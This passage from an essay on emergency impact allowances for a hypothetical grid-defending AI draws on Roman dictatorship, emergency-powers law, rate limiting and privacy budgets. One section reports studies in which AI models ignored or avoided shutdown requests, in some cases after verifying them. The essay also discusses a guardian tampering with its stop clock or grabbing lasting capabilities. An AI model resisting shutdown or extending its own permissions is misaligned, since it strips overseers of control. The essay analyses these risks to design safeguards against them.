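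Emergency rules can last much longer than the emergency. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime detention of Japanese Americans. Ackerman recounts that President Gerald Ford symbolically rescinded the order behind the detentions only in 1976, and that Congress granted compensation in 1988. When Ackerman wrote in 2004, the Court had not formally overruled its decision, and he feared that judges might extend it to the campaign against terrorism. If the grid's overseers add an action to the guardian's permitted list during an outbreak, that addition should expire with the tier so that the next emergency doesn't start from the longer list.

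Removing the measures also uses allowance. Suppose the top tier closes while 4,096 computers are still isolated, and the guardian drops straight to its ordinary allowance of 100 units. Keeping the computers isolated uses 4,096 units an hour, so the allowance lasts about a minute and a half. The guardian must then either exceed its limit or reconnect all the computers at once, including those that still carry the worm.

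An orderly end takes longer. If technicians can check, clean and reconnect 512 computers an hour, the work takes eight hours, and the computers still waiting use 18,432 units. The overseers should approve this stand-down allowance together with the raised one, because defending against a long attack may use up the raised allowance. The stand-down allowance should cover cleaning and reconnecting but no new isolation, and it needs its own deadline, after which the operators take over any remaining work.

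Some work is safe once finished but dangerous if left half done. Moving a region's control computers to a backup network could be harmless overall but leave the region without control if the guardian stops partway. Turner notes that some low-impact plans begin with high-impact steps, and he had no way to allow such plans while also keeping them safe if interrupted. A guardian should therefore start such work only if it can finish or reverse it before the stand-down ends.

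### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic's dictatorship was an emergency office that ended on a set date or when a condition was met. It is only an analogy for a guardian, but few institutions have tested such an arrangement for as long. According to Ackerman, the Senate could propose in a crisis that the two consuls, the ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so the consuls had a strong incentive to resist unless the need was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew the term. By Ackerman's account, there were about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the limit or used his powers to name another dictator at the end of his term.

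The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *The Roman Dictatorship*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and Wilson, in *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, counts at least 85. Each dictator received a stated task, usually a military one, and left office when he had completed it or after six months, whichever came first. Cincinnatus stepped down after 15 days in 458 BC, and he or a relative did so after 21 days in 439 BC. Devereaux thinks early resignation made political sense, since a man who solved the crisis quickly and left won a reputation for public spirit.

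Other restraints reinforced the time limit. The other magistrates stayed in office and could refuse to cooperate with a dictator who overstayed. He could not make laws by himself, and he had no power over the tribunes, officials who protected the people. His soldiers were citizens, and six months gave him little time to win their personal loyalty. *Roman Dictatorship Emergency Government and the Limits of Legality*, a legal-historical article, likewise argues that informal restraints controlled the dictator, not formal legal ones as is commonly believed.

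After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictators for more than a century. Then Sulla marched on Rome and in 82 BC used the threat of his army to make an assembly appoint him dictator. His dictatorship had no time limit, let him legislate alone and put him beyond the tribunes' reach. He resigned after about three years, but Julius Caesar used the same procedure in 49 BC. Caesar's dictatorship was renewed repeatedly until February 44 BC, when he became dictator for life, a month before his assassination. Devereaux regards the dictatorship of Sulla and Caesar as a new office under an old name. He thinks the republic's other safeguards had already failed, since commanders now held armies for years and both men marched on Rome before they became dictators.

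No early Roman dictator stayed on past his six months. The limit disappeared when men with armies had the rules rewritten. Designers of a guardian should therefore worry at least as much about who can change the expiry rule as about whether the guardian obeys it. One protection is to delay any change to the rule until the current emergency is over.

Two of Rome's other protections do not transfer well to a guardian. The consuls resisted appointing a dictator because he outranked them, but a guardian's overseers may lose nothing by raising its allowance and may even gain power. A guardian also has no political career that would depend on a reputation for leaving early.

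### Whether the guardian would accept the end

Turner's formula makes an AI leave its off-switch alone as long as the scaled penalty for disabling it exceeds 1, but a large allowance can remove this protection. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how current AI agents respond when told to stop. It inserted stop requests into recorded software work and asked seven models to respond, 63,000 times in all. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

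One of the six requests resembles an expiring allowance. It was a notice that the model had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and must stop at once. In earlier runs without the signature check, this request produced more non-compliance than any other, 20.6% on the programming tasks and 31.1% on the command-line tasks. Some models took it as a reason to hurry, including Kimi K3, which wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In other responses, models said that the work was nearly finished, and on the programming tasks refusals to stop became more common later in the job. A guardian told to stop when a worm is down to 5% of its peak would be in much the same position, because its work would also be nearly finished.

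The check made most models more compliant, but in the developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Without the check, some models also stopped when they should not have. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 stop requests that the researchers had planted in files, and an attacker could end a guardian's response in the same way. These tests replayed software jobs, and in the two sets of benchmark tasks the models' commands had no effect, so the results are weak evidence about a system that holds real power during an emergency.

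Clear instructions can make AI models less likely to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned partway through a set of maths problems that asking for another problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 72% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that such tests are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake.

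He also argues that an urgent request to shut down should make an AI suspect that continuing would be disastrous, so an AI that cares about avoiding disaster will prefer to stop. This argument is plausible for a deliberate command but not for an automatic expiry. When a tier closes because nobody extended it, the guardian learns only that time has run out. It might even conclude that the overseers are in trouble and need its help.

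*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes making AI agents indifferent to when they stop by training them to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would rather clean 100 computers than 50 in three days, but it has no preference between either of these and any result that takes ten days. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, the agent maximises its expected score while ignoring the probabilities of running for different lengths of time, so it acts as if it could not influence when people stop it.

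Suppose a guardian has an equal chance of running for three days, in which it would clean 30 computers, or ten days, in which it would clean 100. Tampering with the clock would raise the chance of ten days to 90%, but the guardian would clean one fewer computer in either case. An ordinary score-maximiser compares 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 65 with 0.1 × 29 + 0.9 × 99 = 92, and tampers. Thornley's agent uses the original 50% chances for both options, so it compares 65 with 0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × 99 = 64, and leaves the clock alone.

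The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing courses of action of the same length, so that it learns to vary them. Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents trained this way on small grid maps performed well and varied the lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice* extends the method to four language models, in a new setting where they could give something up to influence when a shutdown happened. The share of answers that did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than with conventional training, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain. Some answers still did so, and the results are early evidence from small tests.

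Thorstad objects that indifference to run length makes an agent give up large gains. On one of the grid maps, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five and lets it collect a second coin. A conventionally trained agent tends to press the button, while the indifferent one randomises between the short run and the long one, and would do so even if the long run were worth a thousand coins. For a guardian this loss seems acceptable, since its overseers don't want it to extend its own permission. The randomising is more worrying. An indifferent agent won't give anything up for a longer run, but it may take an extension half of the time if doing so requires no sacrifice, so the ban on touching the off-switch and its records is still necessary.

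Indifference to shutdown also doesn't cover the most common ending, in which a raised allowance expires and the guardian keeps running with 100 units. Its run may last just as long with 100 units as with 10,000, so Thornley's agent can still prefer the larger allowance and work for it. One way round this is to give the raised allowance to a separate copy of the guardian that runs only for the emergency and shuts down when the tier closes. The permission then ends when the copy's run ends, and the training is meant to make the agent indifferent to when that happens. The ordinary guardian, or the operators, would have to carry out the stand-down.

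## Reserves and the carrying over of unspent allowance

When a tier closes early, the guardian may have thousands of units left, and on most ordinary days it uses few or none of its 100 units. The overseers have to decide whether it may keep these units for later. A reserve is allowance held unspent for a future emergency. The word also refers to the means of responding, such as the machines, access and knowledge that a fire brigade keeps ready. A guardian can have the allowance without the means, or the reverse, and in a fast crisis it needs both. The grid numbers in this section are again invented.

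### Permission without means

Suppose the guardian has permission to use 100,000 units a day but no remote connection to the control computers, so repair crews must unplug each infected computer by hand. The crews manage 10 an hour. Because the worm doubles every 6 hours, they gain on it only while the number of infected computers is below

crews' rate × doubling time ÷ ln 2 = 10 × 6 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 87

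The number of infected computers passes 87 at about hour 39. If the crews start after that, the outbreak grows faster than they can unplug computers, although the guardian has enough units to isolate more than 4,000.

Remote switches would solve this, but fitting them to all 10,000 control computers at the same pace would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and the worm reaches 4,096 computers in three days. The switches therefore have to be in place before the outbreak, and by then someone has to have worked out which computers can be switched off together without causing a blackout.

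Building the means to black out the grid is itself an impact and has to be counted. If fitting each switch takes a computer out of service for half an hour, the whole job uses 5,000 units, which is 50 days of the ordinary allowance. That figure doesn't include the more important change, that the guardian can now black out the grid within minutes. Under Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation, this new ability would count against the allowance when the guardian fitted the switches. That would be on a quiet day, when the allowance is smallest, so the guardian probably could not build them at all.

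If people install the switches, the guardian's account may show no charge even though its power has grown enormously. A guardian that wanted more power would then gain more by asking for equipment than for units of allowance. A separate account of the guardian's means would close this gap. People would decide in calm periods what to build and record what the guardian could do with it if it ignored its allowance.

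The overseers can also limit the guardian's actions directly. A blackout requires 5,000 computers to be off for a day, so they could add a physical interlock that stops the guardian from switching off more than 4,500 at once. This limit doesn't depend on the impact measure, so it works even if the measure is wrong. The guardian could still isolate all the infected computers at hour 72, but not the 8,192 at hour 78.

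### Bostrom's capacity on standby

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for building a preventive capacity before anyone needs it, though it concerns policing by states, not a guardian AI. The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

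Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory has published a result and that a blogger is about to explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. In a bad case, governments would have only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system capable of stopping every attempt would take many years to build, so it would have to exist already. He suggests that it may be feasible to develop the ability to watch and intercept people in advance but at first use it far below its full extent, which would create a large reserve of capability with little permission to use it.

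Bostrom admits that even a system on standby has drawbacks, and he calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes a warning by Sanchez about cameras installed in every home and activated only by warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and too useful to anyone who later wanted to control the population. As a safeguard, Bostrom proposes requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate, and showing each decision-maker only the information that person needs. He says further study is needed to determine how likely this is to work in practice.

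Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger by forestalling a worse one begun in a panic. He thinks even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. But he does not judge the overall balance. He deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides, and he suggests starting with partial measures such as better tracking of materials and equipment in biotechnology.

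Bostrom's argument about timing carries over well to a guardian, since the grid's switches take six weeks to fit and the worm needs three days. His argument about forestalling a worse project is weaker, because it depends on careful people keeping control of the system, which may not happen. Bostrom himself notes that the plotters in the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, and that during the Cold War more American officers were physically able to launch nuclear weapons than were authorized to.

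A guardian's means are more dangerous than its unspent units because the means do not expire. When a tier closes, the allowance falls to 100 units a day, but the switches stay where they are. Requiring several people to release the interlock would help, but if collecting their approvals takes six hours, the worm doubles in that time.

### An allowance that refills

Network engineers have a standard rule for carrying over unspent allowance, which limits how much data a customer sends on average but still allows an occasional burst. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter from a textbook on computer networks, describes a notional bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate. Sending a packet of data removes a token, and tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. An internet standard, Shenker and Wroclawski's *General Characterization Parameters* (1997), defines the bucket by its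 fill rate and depth, both of which must be positive.

For a guardian, the tokens are impact units. The balance grows by r units a day up to a ceiling C, and each action subtracts its impact. In any period of T days,

total impact ≤ C + r × T

In any period of T days, the guardian can use at most C + r × T units, because the balance is at most C at the start and at most r × T more can arrive before the end. With r = 100 units a day and C = 1,000 units, the limit for any ten days is 1,000 + 100 × 10 = 2,000 units. At these values, an empty balance takes ten days to fill.

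The same guardian can use up to 1,100 units in a single day if it starts with a full balance. That is more than the 1,000-unit tier allows, and the guardian needs no evidence of a threat to use them. A guardian that does almost nothing between emergencies will have a full balance nearly all the time, so on any ordinary day it could mistakenly keep 45 healthy computers switched off, compared with four under a plain limit of 100.

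A reserve gives the guardian more time to act. With 100 units, hour 12 is the latest it can isolate every infected computer for a day. With a full balance of 1,000, it can still do so at hour 30, when isolating 32 computers takes 768 units. Each further doubling of the ceiling adds only six hours. The reserve has to last only until people can decide on a higher tier, so if they answer within 12 hours, a ceiling of 400 would be enough to isolate those 32 computers until then.

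Engineers often apply two buckets at once, a small one to limit the peak and a larger one to limit the average. The guardian could have a second account that refills by 200 units a day up to a ceiling of 200. It could then use at most 200 + 200 = 400 units in any one day, although the ten-day limit would still be 2,000. Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* gives the general rule that, over any length of time, the smaller of the two bounds applies.

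Designers must also decide what happens when the balance is too low. The textbook chapter lists three options for a packet: delay it until enough tokens have arrived, drop it, or mark it and send it, so that routers further along may discard it. Delay would not help a plan that needs more than C units, because the balance can never exceed C. Marking would not work either, because a blackout can't be discarded later the way a packet can. The guardian should refuse the action and ask for a higher tier.

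Another detail of the internet standard could partly fix the impact measure. Shenker and Wroclawski treat any packet smaller than a minimum size as if it had that size. When impact is measured by counting computers out of service, rewriting the software on all 10,000 control computers has zero impact. If each computer the guardian changed counted as at least one unit, the rewrite would use 10,000 units, ten times the ceiling, although this minimum would not reflect how dangerous the new software was.

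### Lapse, carry over up to a ceiling, or carry over without limit

The table compares three ways of treating unspent units after the guardian has gone a year without using any. All three grant 100 units a day, and the first applies that limit to any 24-hour period.

| Rule for unspent units | Most the guardian can use in the next day | Most it can use in the next ten days |
|---|---|---|
| They lapse | 100 | 1,000 |
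| They carry over up to 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| They carry over without limit | 36,600 | 37,500 |

Unlimited carry-over defeats the purpose of tiers. A guardian that uses none of its allowance for a year saves 36,500 units, more than three times the daily allowance at the 10,000-unit tier, and can use them without any evidence of a threat. After 1,200 such days, it would have the 120,000 units needed to cause a blackout. The longer the guardian goes without an emergency, the more damage one error could do, and the more likely its overseers are to stop paying attention.

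The main argument against letting units lapse is that people rush to use what they are about to lose. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this with data on purchases by the US federal government, where many budgets expire at the end of the financial year. The last week accounted for nearly 9% of the year's spending, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

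A year-end rush does not prove waste, because an agency may sensibly hold money back for surprises and then spend it on useful things. Liebman and Mahoney therefore also compared quality, and found that information technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower ratings than the others. This is better evidence of waste than the rush itself, although it covers only one kind of purchase. They also analysed what agencies would gain if they could carry unused funds into the next year.

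The analogy with a government department holds only in part. An official may worry that an unspent budget will lead to a smaller one next year. A guardian gets no credit for looking busy, and leaving some of its allowance unspent won't shrink the next one unless its overseers base future allowances on past use, which they should avoid.

An AI that maximises a score under a hard cap could follow the incentive to use up expiring allowance more thoroughly than any official. Units that expire at midnight are worth nothing to it afterwards, so it will use them on any action with a positive expected gain. Suppose it has 60 units left and could isolate two healthy computers for a day, using 48 units, for a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $10,000 of damage. The expected gain is $10, so it isolates them. A mild penalty of $1 a unit would stop this, because the action would then cost $48.

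The penalty may not prevent a subtler way of wasting expiring units. Agencies can spend money that is about to expire on equipment that lasts. A guardian could likewise use the last units of a tier to install monitoring programs or open new connections, which would make it more capable in every later emergency. That gain could easily outweigh a mild penalty, so the rules for the tier should bar the guardian from building lasting capabilities.

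The incentive remains even when unspent units carry over up to a ceiling. The guardian's balance is normally full, and each day's 100 new units are then lost unless it uses some. If it uses 100 units today, 900 remain, and tomorrow the balance is full again. The only disadvantage is a slightly smaller reserve if an emergency happens in between. The mild penalty is therefore needed under this rule too.

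The three rules matter more for the size of the worst error than for waste, and public budgets are a poor guide here. There is a good case for letting agencies keep unspent money, because it does no harm in their accounts, but saved permission is a standing risk. For a guardian, a low ceiling on saved units seems best, perhaps a few hundred, enough to cover the hours before people can respond. Units left over from a raised tier should lapse when the tier closes, because the evidence that justified them has gone. If the guardian needed 6,144 of its 10,000 units on the last day, the other 3,856 should not go into the ordinary account.

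### Spending one threat's allowance on another

The grid's overseers may keep a separate account for each threat, partly to prevent bad incentives. This raises the question of whether the guardian may use units allotted for the flood against the worm.

Pooling reduces the total allowance needed. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes this for data streams that share a router. If each of N streams has its own bucket, the router must allow for N full buckets at once to cover the worst case. The streams rarely all burst together, so engineers can often plan for much less. In the chapter's example, two streams have buckets of 200 and 300, and their combined limit is 400.

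Suppose the guardian watches for a worm, a flood and a power-station fire, and each threat has its own reserve of 1,000 units, so the guardian could use 3,000 units at once. If each threat has a 10% chance of needing its full reserve in a given ten days, and the chances are independent, all three will need their full reserves in the same period once in 1,000 periods on average. A shared limit of 2,000 units would cover every other case and reduce the worst error by a third.

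The saving from a shared limit disappears if the threats arrive together. A storm that causes the flood may also start the fire, and an attacker who knows about the shared limit will release the worm during the storm. Network engineers can estimate how often bursts coincide because they have records of enormous numbers of packets, and the bursts are mostly not coordinated on purpose. A guardian's overseers will have few past emergencies to learn from, and some of the threats will come from intelligent opponents. They should base the shared limit on which threats could plausibly strike together, and treat the calculation for independent threats as a best case.

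Borrowing goes further than pooling. In the Linux system for controlling network traffic, a stream may use its parent's capacity when other streams leave it idle, and it never has to return it. In the textbook chapter's example, three streams that borrow from the same parent get 50, 50 and 100 kilobits a second when all are sending. If the third stops, the first two get 100 each. Unused capacity can't be saved for later, so borrowing it takes nothing from the other streams.

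An unused impact allowance is not wasted, because the world stays as it was. A guardian that borrowed whenever another account was idle would tend to use all its allowances on whichever threat was active. Borrowing also separates a permission from the evidence for it. If the overseers granted 20,000 units because a flood was likely, that evidence does not justify isolating 20,000 computer-hours' worth of machines to contain a worm.

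The units may not even fit the new task. A permission limited to a place and a tool, such as opening flood gates on one river, does not cover isolating computers. The overseers can move units between threats, but they should treat this as a new grant, with its own evidence and list of permitted actions. The ordinary reserve is the exception because it belongs to no particular threat, so the guardian can use it on whichever one comes first.

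### Overdrafts and repayment

At hour 36, the worm has infected 64 computers, and isolating them for a day takes 1,536 units. A guardian with a full balance of 1,000 is 536 short. The overseers could let it overdraw its balance and make up the shortfall from later refills. At 100 units a day, it would take more than five days to get back to zero and more than fifteen to fill the reserve.

If the guardian must repay its overdraft, and the overdraft can never exceed D, the guardian uses at most C + D + r × T in any T days. A bucket with a ceiling of C + D has the same bound, so a repayable overdraft of 536 units is equivalent to a ceiling of 1,536. The overseers may find it easier to approve an overdraft than a higher ceiling, but they should judge both by C + D. Without repayment, each overdraft can add as many as D units, and nothing limits the total unless the overseers also limit the number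 of overdrafts.

However, repayment leaves the guardian weakest just after an emergency, when it may need to deal with the last infected computers or a second outbreak. An attacker could exploit this by releasing a small worm, waiting for the guardian to overdraw its account, and releasing the main one during the five days in which the guardian has no units. Putting 50 units of each day's refill toward the debt and keeping 50 available would reduce the problem, but the guardian would then need almost eleven days to clear the debt.

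Mohammadi's separate, recorded exception avoids most of this. The overseers grant the missing 536 units for that worm, and the ordinary account carries no debt afterwards. That account refills at its usual rate, so the guardian has 100 units the next day. If the overseers answer in time, the exception seems clearly better than an overdraft.

An overdraft is useful only when no overseer answers the guardian. It should be small, limited to reversible actions, and closed after use until a person has reviewed it, like the provisional grants at the lower tiers. The review can also settle the debt. If the threat was real, the overseers cancel the debt so that the guardian isn't left defenceless for having done its job. If it was a false alarm, the debt stands, and the guardian has less to spend while people find out what went wrong. Someone other than the guardian has to decide whether the threat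 was real, because a guardian that could cancel its own debts would have a reason to treat every alarm as real.

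## Renewing an allowance without making it permanent

A raised allowance that expires after three days is limited in practice only if the overseers sometimes refuse to renew it. A Roman dictator could not renew his six-month term, but a guardian's overseers need a way to renew the allowance, because a worm can outlast any period they choose in advance. The grid numbers in this section are again invented.

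### What repeated grants add up to

If the overseers grant the guardian 10,000 units for one day and renew the grant every morning, nothing limits the total. A year of renewals comes to 3,650,000 units, enough to keep more than 400 computers out of service all year. Smaller grants only postpone this, since at 1,000 units a day the total reaches the same figure in ten years.

If each renewal is half the size of the last, the total is

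10,000 + 5,000 + 2,500 + 1,250 + …

which never reaches 20,000, however often the overseers renew. In general, if the first grant is G and each later one is a fraction q of the one before, the total stays below G ÷ (1 − q).

The grants have to shrink fast enough for this to work. If the second grant is half the first, the third is a third of the first, the fourth is a quarter of the first, and so on, the total eventually passes any figure. But it grows so slowly, reaching 50,000 on day 83 and 100,000 after about 34 years, that overseers might reasonably accept such a rule anyway.

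Shrinking grants eventually become too small to contain a threat that lasts. Suppose the worm has infected 64 computers, and the manufacturer needs two weeks to produce a repair. Isolating the computers takes 1,536 units a day. Under the halving rule, the guardian has 1,250 units on the fourth day, enough to isolate 52. The other 12 go back into service, and in less than 15 hours the number of infected computers in service grows from 12 to 64.

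Making each grant only 13% smaller than the last would have covered this case. The guardian would still have more than 1,536 units on day 14, and the total would stay below 77,000. But to choose 13%, the overseers would have had to know in advance that the repair would take two weeks. Any rule that limits the total will fail if the threat lasts long enough.

### A privacy budget that resets every day

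Data privacy has the same problem with repeated grants. Differential privacy hides each person's contribution to collected statistics by adding random noise. With a privacy loss of ε, one person's data can change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. Losses from separate releases add up, so designers set a privacy budget, a cap on the total.

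*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined Apple's use of this method through experiments and code analysis. Each item that a Mac sent to Apple had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2. But the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 across four uses, such as learning which emojis people type, and it renewed this budget every day. The permitted loss therefore grew by 16 for each day after the user opted in, reaching 5,840 after a year.

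A privacy loss of 16 allows a factor of almost nine million, so even one day's budget guaranteed very little privacy. These figures are worst cases and do not show that Apple learned anything about a particular user. The researchers asked Apple to publish its choices, give users some control over them, and set meaningful daily and lifetime limits for each device.

Rogers and colleagues had proposed two kinds of running account in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). An odometer reports the total loss so far. A filter has a cap, and stops the analysis as soon as the next release would take the total above it:

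continue if ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ ≤ cap, otherwise halt

The full version also caps the combined probability that the guarantee fails altogether. Researchers solved the difficulty that an analyst usually decides how much privacy loss to allow for the next question after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. According to *DDUO* (2021), a paper on software that tracks privacy loss while a program runs, this freedom doesn't affect the simple sum of the losses, but it slightly weakens the guarantee from a tighter way of adding them up.

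A guardian's overseers also decide on each renewal after seeing how the last one went, so they need a running account across renewals. With an odometer, they would see before each vote how much impact the guardian had used since the emergency began. A filter would stop the guardian at a lifetime total. This suits a guardian less well than an analyst, because stopping would mean abandoning a quarantine rather than losing a statistic.

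The comparison also shows that the permanent account, which never resets, should cover impact that people cannot undo, much like Mohammadi's irreversibility budget. Nobody can take back published information, so yesterday's privacy loss still counts today. An isolated computer can return to service undamaged, so renewing the allowance for isolation each day does much less harm.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

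The other approach is to keep the grant the same size and make each renewal harder to get. Ackerman proposes this for governments and calls it the "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive can act alone for a week or two, and each further period then needs approval from a larger share of the legislature.

| Stage | Who must approve | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The executive alone | One week, or two if the legislature is not in session |
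| First vote | A simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60% | Two months |
| Third vote | 70% | Two months |
| Every later vote | 80% | Two months |

An emergency would therefore need 80% support after a little over six months. He thinks a modern, divided society could not keep that up unless attackers struck repeatedly with devastating effect.

He argues that emergency detention disrupts a person's life far more after six months than after a week, so a longer emergency needs a better justification. He also argues that repeated approval by a bare majority would make people forget that the powers are exceptional.

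The other reasons are about political incentives. A governing party can use an emergency to win elections, and the rising threshold lets an ever smaller minority block its renewal. A president who knows he will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use his powers mildly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it at first, when a majority will pass it anyway, and oppose it later without looking weak.

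He also saw that the escalator gives the executive a stronger motive to hide its mistakes, because it needs more and more votes from people not loyal to it. His remedy is to give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with complete and immediate access to the documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, and the opposition would lead an inquiry after the emergency.

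Poland's constitution shows one problem the escalator is meant to solve. The president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, by 60 days. The emergency powers then end even if the crisis continues, which Ackerman considers an invitation to break the law. A guardian AI would face the same problem if its allowance expired while a worm was still spreading.

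South Africa's constitution also requires a larger majority to keep renewing an emergency, but in fewer steps. A simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and then for up to three months, and each further extension needs 60% of all members. He welcomed this as the first rule of its kind but noted that one party held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes.

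The best-known reply to Ackerman is *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, by Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge. They call his essay brave and the most ambitious attempt of its kind, and point out that he assumes attacks like those of September 2001 will recur often. His scheme does depend heavily on how frequent they are. If they are very rare, the harm of having a standing emergency procedure available may outweigh the benefit of its orderliness. If they are constant, 80% majorities may be easy to get. Ackerman concedes the second point and says no legal structure would protect civil liberties through years of continuous attacks.

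The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet suggested a different answer, that officials in a desperate crisis should openly break the law and let the public decide afterwards whether to excuse them. This keeps emergency powers out of the law books. One objection is that officials who have come to see lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic. For a guardian AI the objection is decisive, because an allowance does not limit a guardian that may exceed it and explain itself later.

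It is also uncertain whether enough legislators would ever vote no. He points to a civil liberties group's scorecard on which 115 members of the US House of Representatives voted with the group at least 80% of the time. Only 88 of the 435 members are needed to block a measure that requires 80% approval. But the same Congress had passed the Patriot Act, an antiterrorism law, by overwhelming margins just after the attacks, so the scorecard supports his case only for the later votes.

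### Renewal as a routine

Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. Under its Basic Law, a declaration lasts at most a year, but a simple majority of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, can renew it any number of times. *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency* (JNS) reports that the Knesset extended the state of emergency again in November 2026 by 8 votes to 1. The extension runs to 18 March 2027, four months instead of the usual year, because a temporary committee formed after the October election could not approve a longer one.

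Eight of nine votes is 89%, which would meet even the escalator's highest threshold if only the votes cast counted. But eight votes is less than 7% of the Knesset's 120 members. A rising threshold therefore has to be a share of all members, as it is in South Africa.

Governments renew emergencies partly because other laws and orders depend on them and would lapse with them. A guardian's overseers could face the same problem if they let ordinary maintenance or monitoring rely on the raised allowance, because ending the tier would then disrupt work unrelated to the worm.

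Shorter periods have not prevented routine renewal either. Shfa News' *الحكومة الإسرائيلية تمدد حالة الطوارئ في الجبهة الداخلية* (2026) reports that ministers extended Israel's separate home-front emergency by two weeks in September 2026, in a telephone vote. In October they extended it again, to 3 November, a week after the election. The Yeshiva World's *ELECTION SECURITY* (2026) reports that security officials still saw a high likelihood of an attack on civilians. The officials may well have been right, and a telephone vote is a sensible way to decide quickly, but it is a poor way to find out whether anyone disagrees.

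A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature extends it, has the same weakness. In July 2026 the Knesset extended wartime emergency rules on the detention of terrorism suspects until 31 January 2027, by votes of 9–0 and 6–0 (NEWSru.co.il, *Чрезвычайные нормы содержания террористов под стражей продлены до января 2027 года*, 2026).

The United States tried to stop national emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Becky Little recounts on History.com that a Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including one President Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and made future emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renewed them.

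Renewal takes only a published notice and a message to Congress. The act also says that each chamber "shall meet" every six months to consider ending an emergency, but as of 2004, according to Ackerman, neither chamber had done so and the courts had found no remedy. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, it has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In 2019, majorities in both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but the Brennan Center notes that the emergency continued.

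*National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the Congressional Research Service counted 30 national emergencies in force on 1 February 2019. There were about 40 in January 2025. *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, counted 51 on 5 November 2026.

The oldest U.S. national emergency still in effect dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends it into its 48th year. The one-sentence justification is that relations are not yet normal and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981. A second Iran emergency, from 1980, stayed in effect after the government lifted its prohibitions in January 1981, according to the Brennan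 Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency that followed the 2001 attacks, for the 25th year in a row. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official who worked on the related financial measures. She wrote that nobody decided to make them permanent and that "renewal simply continued, because letting the authority lapse was unthinkable". She added that nobody wrote these powers with Venezuela, fentanyl or shipping lanes in mind.

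Most of these American emergencies are a legal basis for economic sanctions, and some of the threats have lasted, so the emergencies are weak evidence about a guardian fighting a worm. But they do show that an expiry date achieves little when the person who benefits from the power can renew it alone with a one-sentence reason.

The law may change. Somin (2026, *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*) and fellow legal scholar Joshua Braver propose that an emergency declaration should lapse after 10 to 14 days unless Congress passes a new law. The Brennan Center prefers 30 days. Under either limit, Congress rather than the president would renew an emergency, which is the first half of the escalator. Neither proposal raises the threshold for renewal over time, so a compliant majority could still renew an emergency forever, as in Israel. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against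 tariffs under emergency economic powers limits what a president can do with an emergency, but not how long the emergency lasts.

### Who votes on a guardian's allowance

For the grid, the months in the escalator have to become days. The table uses a panel of overseers and counts votes as a share of all seats. It also shows a smaller panel for comparison.

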